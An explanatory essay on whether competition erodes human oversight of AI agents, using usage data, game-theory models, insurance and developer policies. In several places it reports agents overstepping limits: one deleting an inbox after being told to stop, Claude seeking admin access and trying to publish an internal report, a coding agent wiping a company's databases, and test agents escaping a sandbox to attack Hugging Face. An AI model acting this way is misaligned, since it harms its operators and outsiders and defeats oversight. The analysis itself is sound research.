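# Races to the Bottom in Human Oversight of AI Agents, and Minimum Standards as a Remedy

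## Human oversight of AI agents and what it costs

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party lowers a standard because its rivals do or might, and all of them end up worse off than if none had. Lawyers and economists have argued about such races for decades, mostly over company law, wages, taxes and pollution. Human oversight of AI agents may be a newer example. Companies now let AI systems change software, send messages and spend money, and they save time when their staff check that work less. If one company saves time this way and its rivals cut their own checks in response, oversight could decline across an industry without anyone deciding that the lower level was safe. The usual remedy is a minimum standard, a binding rule that sets a level no competitor may go below.

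### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human direction. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) distinguishes agents from the language models inside them. A language model produces content on request, while an agent takes an open-ended goal, makes a plan and uses tools such as search engines and spreadsheets to carry it out. The user therefore delegates judgement as well as work, as Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it, so errors can occur in both the plan and its execution.

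Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) made through its public interface for developers. Most evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers, whose work is comparatively easy to test, and this evidence may not carry over to law, medicine or finance.

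### Four forms of oversight

Human oversight is people's ability to see what an agent does, judge it, and stop or reverse it. Suppose a company that sells booking software tells an agent to repair its payment page. The agent reads the code, edits a dozen files, runs the tests, downloads a missing component, and deploys the new version to the servers that customers use. The company can supervise this work in four ways, which it can combine.

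Human oversight can require approval before an action, so that the agent shows an engineer the command it proposes to run and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code long worked this way by default for every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

Two papers give a rough idea of how much human attention it takes to approve an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds each approved or denied 18 actions in a simulated day. All 18 decisions took them 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds each. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's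 coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent may act freely, and the other 720 would have paused for a person's decision under manual approval.

At eight seconds each, those 720 stops take about an hour and a half of staff time, and approving all 10,000 actions would take about 22 hours. Waiting for someone to notice the prompts probably adds more time than answering them. Yan's participants sat in front of the screen and read plain-language descriptions, but an engineer at the booking company may be in a meeting when a prompt appears. If she takes ten minutes to notice each one, 720 prompts delay the agent by 120 hours.

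Live monitoring removes the wait. The engineer watches the agent's output as it works and interrupts when something looks wrong, such as when it starts rewriting customer records that nobody asked it to touch. This takes her attention for as long as the agent runs. According to Anthropic, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Watching one of those takes up most of an hour that the agent was supposed to free. Monitoring also gets harder when several agents work at once. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said it was impossible to perceive what the subordinate agents were doing.

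In after-the-fact review, the engineer waits until the agent has finished, then reads the changed code, the test results and perhaps a log of the agent's actions. The agent loses no time, but the engineer has to spend more time reviewing as the agent produces more work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what the agents write. Review also comes too late to stop irreversible actions. If the agent has already deployed a faulty payment page, the engineer finds the fault after customers have paid the wrong amount. Some actions also leave no trace in the code, as when an agent reads a file of passwords while making a flawless repair. Only 20% of the developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

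The company can soften this by letting the agent work freely and asking for one approval just before deployment. Experienced users seem to like such arrangements. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones to constant interruption.

Finally, the company can give a named person, such as the head of operations, the authority to halt the agent, withdraw its access or restore the old payment page without the consent of the team that wants the repair. This adds almost no delay to ordinary work, but it requires a salary, someone on call at night, and a willingness to let the named person overrule a commercial decision.

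Keeping the overseer competent is a less obvious expense, and may be the larger one. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that an overseer's skill depends on practice and that the system takes this practice away, so organisations should have staff do some of the work unaided, much as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and regulators who apply the EU's data protection law expect a human reviewer to have the knowledge to weigh a decision and the authority to overrule it. Passi and Singh warn that an overseer without time, training and authority mainly serves to absorb the blame.

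An agent is worth buying because it works without supervision, so all four forms of oversight reduce its value, and closer supervision reduces it more. A company that drops a check gets the saving immediately, while the benefit of keeping the check appears only on the rare occasions when something goes wrong.

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instruction was in plain English, and nothing in the software enforced it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three near misses among the company's own staff. In the first, Claude queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs spread across hundreds of processors. In the second, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it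 on a public code-sharing site. In the third, after a request for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to get full administrative control. An automated check blocked all three actions.

### How often people check

The largest study of actual behaviour is still the one Anthropic published in February 2026, which drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public interface. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Users seem to move from approving each step towards monitoring the agent and stepping in.

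On the public interface, people appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest tool calls but only 67% of the most complex ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if supervision increased with difficulty, though approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The study has limits, most of which Anthropic lists itself. It covers one provider, a few months and mostly programmers. Claude did the classifying, and the researchers checked by hand and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper bounds. The experienced users are also those who stayed, and people who disliked the agent's work may have left before their 750th session.

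Newer figures the company released in August 2026 show looser oversight. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for the same product, though the two figures may not count the same prompts. The August figures are again the company's own, and come from a post explaining why it was about to change its default.

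Independent surveys are smaller and rely on self-reports, but their findings are similar. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The respondents came from social media and a paid panel and do not represent developers in general. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. The true share who read carefully is probably lower, since few people volunteer that they approve requests without reading them.

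Companies have begun to remove people from routine approval decisions. In April 2026, OpenAI released an automatic review system in which a second agent approves or rejects each action that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions using it stop for a human about 200 times less often than under manual approval. From 14 August, Anthropic made a similar automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users at business customers that adopted the check completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), although customers that choose to adopt a tool may differ from those that don't.

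The new default also makes the data less reliable as evidence of what users choose. Until August, users who let actions through automatically had chosen to do so, but after that many will just have left the settings alone.

### Trust, fatigue or pressure

People are individually approving a smaller share of AI agents' actions, for at least three possible reasons. They may have learned, correctly, that the agent rarely goes wrong. They may be tired of approving each action. Or they may be under pressure from a deadline, an employer or a faster competitor. Usage logs alone are not enough to distinguish these reasons, because confident, tired and hurried engineers all approve actions moments after the prompt.

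Some evidence suggests that users' trust in agents is earned. Interruptions rise alongside automatic approval, which suggests that experienced users are still paying attention, though they may also set harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But a finding by Wu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with well-informed trust. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents. This is a correlation in a small sample, but knowing the risks does not seem to make people check more.

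Fatigue has better evidence, because one experiment held the danger constant. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt asked them to approve a plainly dangerous command. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer at the booking company, so these rates may not apply to such engineers, but that difference less easily explains the decline within a session. Users can also refuse when a question deserves thought. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes and only 3% of its requests for permission, though many of those requests are surely harmless.

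Commercial pressure is the most important explanation for a race to the bottom, but it has the least direct evidence. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that time pressure changes how closely they check agents' work, and one said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found supervision more demanding also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. None of these findings shows that a company cut its checks because a rival had done so. Testing for this would require following similar firms before and after a competitor loosened its approval requirements, but the published usage data do not show which firms compete.

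If trust is driving the change, less approval may do no harm, but if fatigue is driving it, better-designed prompts may help more than a legal rule. Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It would rather they ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent and gains from fewer interruptions, but its argument may still be right, and the results on fatigue support it.

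### Competition between firms and between governments

Competition could weaken oversight at two levels, among firms and among governments. The companies that build agents are, in the words of Kolt, in "a fierce race to win market share", and a product that interrupts less is more pleasant to use. The companies that use agents also compete. If a rival booking firm ships its repairs a day sooner, the slower firm may reconsider its approval step. Governments compete for companies and the jobs, investment and tax revenue they bring, and may relax their rules to attract or keep them. A firm can cut supervision in an afternoon by changing a setting, while a government has to change or withhold a law. Most of the rules proposed in 2026 concern testing, audits and disclosure, with little about how people supervise an agent at work.

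Three terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, are useful at both levels. An external harm is harm that one party's choice does to people who had no part in it, such as customers whose card details leak because the booking firm let its agent deploy unchecked. A best reply is the choice that leaves a party best off, given what the others are doing. In an equilibrium, every party is making its best reply, so nobody gains by changing course alone.

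An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Two booking firms may each do best by dropping human approval, whatever the other does, so both drop it even if both would prefer that neither did. Whether they are in that position depends on how much each gains from speed and how much of the harm it bears itself.

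## What makes competition a race to the bottom

Competition can weaken oversight without being a race to the bottom, because the firms may be better off with fewer checks. A small numerical example shows which facts distinguish the two cases.

### Two vendors in a market worth 12

Two vendors sell similar AI agents and split a market worth 12 units of money equally, so each has sales of 6. Human oversight, such as making the agent stop for approval before it deploys code, costs a vendor 1. A vendor that drops oversight saves 1, and if it drops oversight alone, it also takes 3 in sales from its rival, because customers prefer an agent that doesn't interrupt them. But its agent causes more accidents, which put customers off AI agents in general. Each vendor that drops oversight therefore causes a loss of 2 to itself and another 2 to its rival.

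In the table, the first number in each cell is vendor A's profit and the second is vendor B's.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A drops oversight** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A and B both keep oversight, each earns 6 − 1 = 5. If only A drops it, A earns 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 and B earns 6 − 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. If both drop it, neither takes customers from the other, and each earns 6 − 2 − 2 = 2.

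Dropping oversight earns a vendor 2 more whatever its rival does (7 instead of 5, or 2 instead of 0). So both drop it and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 5 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of the four payoffs, here 7, 5, 2 and 0. Each vendor can decide from its own payoffs, without predicting its rival's choice or knowing its rival's profits. Even if vendor A believes B's promise to keep its checks, A still earns more by dropping its own.

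To generalise, let *k* be the cost of oversight, *s* the sales a vendor takes from its rival by dropping oversight alone, and *h* the loss each vendor suffers for every vendor that drops it. Dropping oversight changes a vendor's profit by *s* + *k* − *h*, where *s* is a gain in sales if the rival keeps oversight and an avoided loss if the rival has already dropped it. Each vendor therefore profits from dropping oversight, whatever its rival does, if *s* + *k* exceeds *h*. If both drop it, each saves *k* but loses 2*h*, so both end up worse off if *k* is less than 2*h*. The competition is a race to the bottom when both conditions hold, as they do here (3 + 1 > 2, and 1 < 4).

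Lost customers and shared accidents can each cause a race without the other. With no customers to win (*s* = 0), there is still a race if *k* lies between *h* and 2*h*, because each vendor ignores the loss it inflicts on its rival. If a vendor that dropped its checks bore the whole loss of 4, there would still be a race whenever *s* + *k* exceeded 4. In the example the sum is exactly 4, so any increase in *s* would restart the race. Without either cause there is no race, because a vendor that bears the whole loss and wins no customers drops its checks only when they cost more than they are worth.

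The vendors also compete repeatedly, which can give them a reason to keep their oversight. Suppose each keeps its checks until it sees the other drop them, and then drops its own for good. A vendor that drops first gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later period, so it does better to keep its checks if it values next period's profit at more than 40% of this period's. If the rival needs two periods to notice, the threshold rises to about 63%. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, argues that AI development lacks the conditions for this kind of cooperation, which include patient players and visible actions. Visibility is the harder condition to meet for oversight, because a competitor can see whether an agent asks for approval but not how carefully the vendor's staff read the logs.

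### When dropping oversight is efficient

Oversight can cost more than it is worth, and firms may then be right to drop it. Each vendor that drops its checks also does external harm *e*, so society saves *k* and loses 2*h* + *e* per vendor. The sales *s* cancel out because they only move from one vendor to the other. Dropping checks is therefore efficient, meaning total gains exceed total losses, only when *k* exceeds 2*h* + *e*.

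Suppose *e* is 1 and *h* is still 2. If oversight costs less than 4, both vendors lose when both drop it, and they are in a race. At a cost of 4.5, each vendor gains 0.5 when both drop oversight, but outsiders lose 2 in total, so society is worse off by 1. At 5.5, the vendors gain 3 in total and outsiders still lose 2, so dropping oversight is efficient. When the cost is between 4 and 5, there is no race in the strict sense, because the vendors prefer the lower standard. They would oppose a binding minimum, although outsiders would need one just as much as in a race.

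The example leaves out what customers gain from an agent that interrupts them less. This gain can be large, and a full account would add it to the savings. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares a race to the bottom on safety with a price war, in which sellers also make each other worse off but buyers benefit. So firms' regret alone is not enough reason to stop a competition.

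Legal scholars have had the same debate about competition between governments. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) points out that "race to the bottom" combines a claim about what competition does to rules with a claim about whether the result is bad. In the traditional story, two identical states both set pollution standards at seven on a ten-point scale. One lowers its standard to attract factories, the other follows, and both end at four, with as many factories as before and dirtier air. Richard Revesz answered that a state loosens its rules only as far as its residents consider the extra wages worth the extra pollution, so competition should lead to an efficient result.

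Swire replied that this holds only if officials can measure costs and benefits accurately, pollution stays inside the state, and governments do what their citizens want. Measurement is especially hard for AI agents. A vendor can time how long an approval step takes, but the accidents the step prevents are rare and leave no record. The firm will therefore tend to know *k* much better than *h* or *e*, and it may mistake a race to the bottom for an efficient loosening of oversight.

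*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get only 1 each, but unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Safety is better for both once the chance of disaster passes about 13%. A player who looks at only one round could miss this and conclude that cutting corners is good for everyone. A company that reviews its approval steps one at a time could make the same mistake, since removing any single step saves time and rarely does visible damage.

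A rule helps only if developers' individual incentives conflict with their common interest. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated developers who can skip safety work to go faster, at the risk of a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize was close and unsafe developers worked 1.5 times as fast, the developers as a group did better by skipping safety work if the chance of a setback was below about 33%. Above about 78%, they chose safety without any rule. Only between these two levels did they skip safety work against their common interest. These percentages come from a stylised model and are weak evidence about real companies. The model also measures welfare as the developers' own average payoff, so counting effects on outsiders would shrink the range in which skipping safety is best.

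### Assurance games and races to be first

In an assurance game, each vendor is willing to keep oversight if it is sure the other will. The example becomes an assurance game if customers and courts penalize a vendor that drops oversight alone. Suppose this penalty lowers the lone dropper's payoff by a further 3, from 7 to 4, and disappears when both drop oversight, because then neither stands out. A vendor should then keep oversight if its rival keeps it (5 against 4) and drop it if its rival drops it (2 against 0). Both keeping and both dropping oversight are equilibria, and the vendors could get stuck in the worse one because they mistrust each other.

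The remedy depends on which game firms are in. Firms in an assurance game may need only a credible promise or an inspector who reports that the rival's checks are still in place, while firms in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes their payoffs, such as a fine. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing towards artificial superintelligence are in an assurance game, because losing control of such a system would be so dangerous that each state should prefer mutual restraint.

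Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model when competing firms race and when they can hold back. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once capabilities outrun safety, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms can hold back. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, much as in an assurance game. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The model covers development speed, not oversight, but hidden cuts to oversight should have a similar effect.

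The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model compete to get ahead. In a race to be first, the earliest finisher takes the largest reward, and a firm can speed up by hiring people or buying more computers while keeping all its checks. The race becomes a race to the bottom only when the checks slow the firm down. Askell and colleagues add that the advantage of being first is uncertain, since late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes, and that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest from the hazard that firms impose on one another. Banning oversight cuts would remove one way to win the contest, but firms would still compete on speed.

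### Three test cases

The vendors' example rests on four premises. Oversight is costly, buyers cannot see it or will not pay for it, customers switch to the firm that drops it, and some of the harm falls on others. Real agents fit these premises to different degrees. (The two vendors also have identical costs, and firms with unequal costs may want different rules.)

Coding assistants fit this pattern only partly. Supervising one takes a lot of time, as the hundreds of approval stops in OpenAI's snapshot suggest, and an individual programmer can switch tools quickly. Buyers see the approval prompts on their own screens, and many switch them off, but they can't see how many accidents the prompts prevent. Much of the harm from accidents falls on the buyer. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's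 *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The backups were lost too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. Nobody watching live could have stopped this in time, though an approval step or narrower access rights might have. A company that risks its own data this way may be making a mistake, but it is not in a race to the bottom unless its competitors are pushing it or its customers share the loss.

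A payments agent that settles a company's invoices is a weaker example of a race to the bottom. The company can require human approval only for payments above a certain amount, so oversight costs little relative to the money at stake. A misdirected payment shows up on a bank statement, and the finance department has good reason to insist on limits and little reason to switch to a vendor without them. The incentives change if the agent spends other people's money, such as a client's deposit. The clients didn't choose the agent and may not know it exists, while the company that runs it still saves the staff time that oversight would take.

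An agent that a developer uses only inside its own company has no buyer who could ask for more supervision or pay for it. Customers can still switch to a rival that lets its internal agents run unchecked, because that rival may release a better product sooner. The harm can also fall on outsiders. According to the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in deciding how OpenAI supervised the test. Of the three cases, this one is closest to the vendors' example, although whether developers actually cut their checks because rivals do is a separate, empirical question.

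### Will buyers and insurers pay for oversight?

The best reason to doubt that competition causes a race to the bottom is that careless firms should lose business. If buyers and insurers prefer well-supervised agents, *s* shrinks or turns negative, and a vendor that drops oversight loses customers. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and customers penalize them for failures.

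*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalises this argument. It models several firms that build products on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad advice about cancellations. The firms bear the cost of accidents. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. This reverses the vendors' example, since customers move towards the safer firm.

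The result is hard to apply to human oversight. Tsoy studies extra safety training and assumes that it doesn't make the product less useful, whereas an approval step slows the agent down. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. The provider of the underlying model may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value of that work. For agents, the provider often designs the permission prompts and sets the defaults.

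In the vendors' example, buyers and insurers can stop the race if their combined rewards for keeping oversight exceed *s* + *k* − *h*, which is 2. An insurance discount of 1.5 and 1 more in revenue from cautious customers would be enough. For this to work, buyers and insurers must be able to check that the oversight is real, and they must stand to lose from accidents. Outsiders have no discount to offer, so their protection depends on liability. If courts made each vendor that dropped oversight pay for the harm *e*, dropping it would be profitable only when *s* + *k* exceeded *h* + *e*. But a firm can't pay out more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the largest accidents.

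Insurers have so far done more to avoid the risk than to price it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, published exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, according to the National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. An exclusion gives a company a reason to supervise its agents by leaving it with the whole loss, but it doesn't reward better supervision as a lower premium would. Infosecurity Magazine warns that where cyber insurers do cover AI, a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and some insurers exclude a single AI failure that hits many customers at once.

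Some newer insurance products come closer to supporting the objection. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. From January 2027 the insurer Cowbell will cover small and medium-sized US businesses when their agents exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. An insurer that pays when an agent skips a required approval has a reason to ask which approvals its clients require. But Cowbell's policy is for companies that use agents, and a developer testing an unreleased agent on its own servers is much harder to insure. Stewarts notes that such a developer's cyber policy will not automatically cover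 an attack by its agent on someone else.

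## Whether AI developers loosen oversight because rivals do

A race to the bottom seems most plausible when developers test agents on their own servers, because they have few buyers or insurers to please. The evidence for such a race comes from mathematical models, one experiment, and the companies' written rules and recent conduct. Most of it concerns safety in general rather than how people supervise agents.

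### Models of a race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that later papers on AI races often cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *m* and chooses a level of precaution *q* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *q* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *r*, so *r* measures how much it minds losing.

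Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If *n* teams all choose the same *q*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers *q* by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*m*, and winning is worth *qr* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut therefore gains it *dqr*/*m*. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *d*/*n*. Gain and cost are equal when *q* = *m*/(*rn*), and at that point no team profits from cutting further. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.)

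When *m* and *r* are both 1, two teams choose a precaution level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. If the teams mind losing half as much (*r* = 0.5), two teams take full precautions and five teams choose 0.4. A larger *m* also leads teams to take more precautions, because they gain less by skimping on them.

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose from a cut. But more teams mean less danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *r* at 0.5 and *m* at 6, the model's formula gives a disaster risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

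In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has the strongest reason to cut back on safety. This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. But Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival pulls ahead. The latter looks more realistic, because firms revise their checks on agents all the time. A rule could also require firms to disclose whether staff still review what their agents do, without requiring them to disclose how strong their models are.

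*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed, and the probability of catastrophe rises. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that this happens because a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

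Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raise it when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore increase that risk in a concentrated market.

In the models, one firm's restraint can slow its rivals, but how much this achieves varies. UChicago Harris reports that if one company can credibly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that rivals slow only part of the way, and that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In its model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures are illustrative,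 since the 18 months come from another group's scenario and not from data. The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it doesn't cover labs that race by dropping safety checks.

In all of these models, speed comes at the expense of safety and being first is worth a lot, so some loss of safety is almost built in. The models can show what makes the loss worse, such as more rivals or a narrower lead, but they can't show that real companies face these conditions. Tsoy's model of firms that bear the losses from their own accidents gives the opposite result, partly because safety work there doesn't make the product less useful. Whether competition weakens a given check therefore depends a lot on whether the check slows the developer down. Waiting for a person's approval clearly does, while automated monitoring mostly uses computing power.

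Experts consider competition between AI developers a serious risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics, defined as racing that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the top risk. The experts put the chance that it leads to catastrophe (something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years at 16.6% if nothing changes. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. These are opinions about the future rather than reports of what the experts had seen firms do.

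### Paid participants in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* at least observes behaviour. The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each played a company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, both players chose either "safe", which moved them one step forward, or "unsafe", which moved them one and a half. If one chose unsafe and the other chose safe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units for the round and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

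Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The table shows what these rules imply for players who stick to one option in a race of average length, and how often participants chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

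| Maximum risk | Each earns if both are always safe | Each earns if both are always unsafe | Unsafe player earns against a safe rival | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56.4% |

In the 10% group, unsafe play was the sensible choice, and two unsafe players did slightly better than two safe ones, so that group was not in a race to the bottom. The other two groups played something like an assurance game. Safe play earned the most against a safe rival, but a safe player facing an unsafe rival lost the race and earned about 5, slightly or much less than an unsafe player would have. Participants in these groups could have earned 59 each if both had played safe, but they chose unsafe play more than half the time.

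The researchers preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference to behaviour, and participants' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

Their main findings come from later, exploratory analysis. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In one of the main regressions, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This pattern is expected in an assurance game, and it is close to the claim that firms drop checks because rivals do. In the researchers' preregistered model, however, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also warn against reading the link as causal, because each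 move depends on everything that happened before it.

The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the estimate was borderline in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimate also applies only when both players had chosen the safe option in the previous round. For players who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe rival, the combined estimate suggests more risk-taking when ahead.

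Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. Unsafe play paid more in each round, and people might have chosen it just as often alone. Participants also saw their rival's choice after every round, which companies rarely can do. They risked a few pounds in a 20-minute session, and an unsafe choice could not hurt anyone outside the race. Companies can push harm onto others, which should make them more reckless than the participants, but they also answer to customers, lawyers and regulators. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger. It is best read as evidence that people in a race respond to what a rival has just done, even when they would earn more if both were careful.

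### OpenAI's competitor clause

A company can write the same kind of response into its own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) governs models that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

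In this version, OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this passage.

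The clause shows that OpenAI expected a rival's conduct to affect its own standards, but it does not show that OpenAI has lowered them. Under the second condition, the first sign of that would be a public announcement. The conditions also make the clause milder than simple matching, because OpenAI would not lower its standards as far as its rival had. A rival could read the clause as a warning that cutting safeguards will gain it less of an advantage than it hopes, much as the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation between two vendors that compete repeatedly.

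The third condition rests on an argument about marginal risk, the harm that one more release adds to what is already possible. The argument has some force for dangerous knowledge, because a model that gives instructions for a weapon may add little harm if anyone can already get the same instructions from a rival's model. It doesn't apply to agents that act on their own. An unsupervised agent that breaks into someone's servers does its own damage, however many other companies leave theirs unsupervised. A company that supervised its agents less because its rivals did would therefore add to the total harm.

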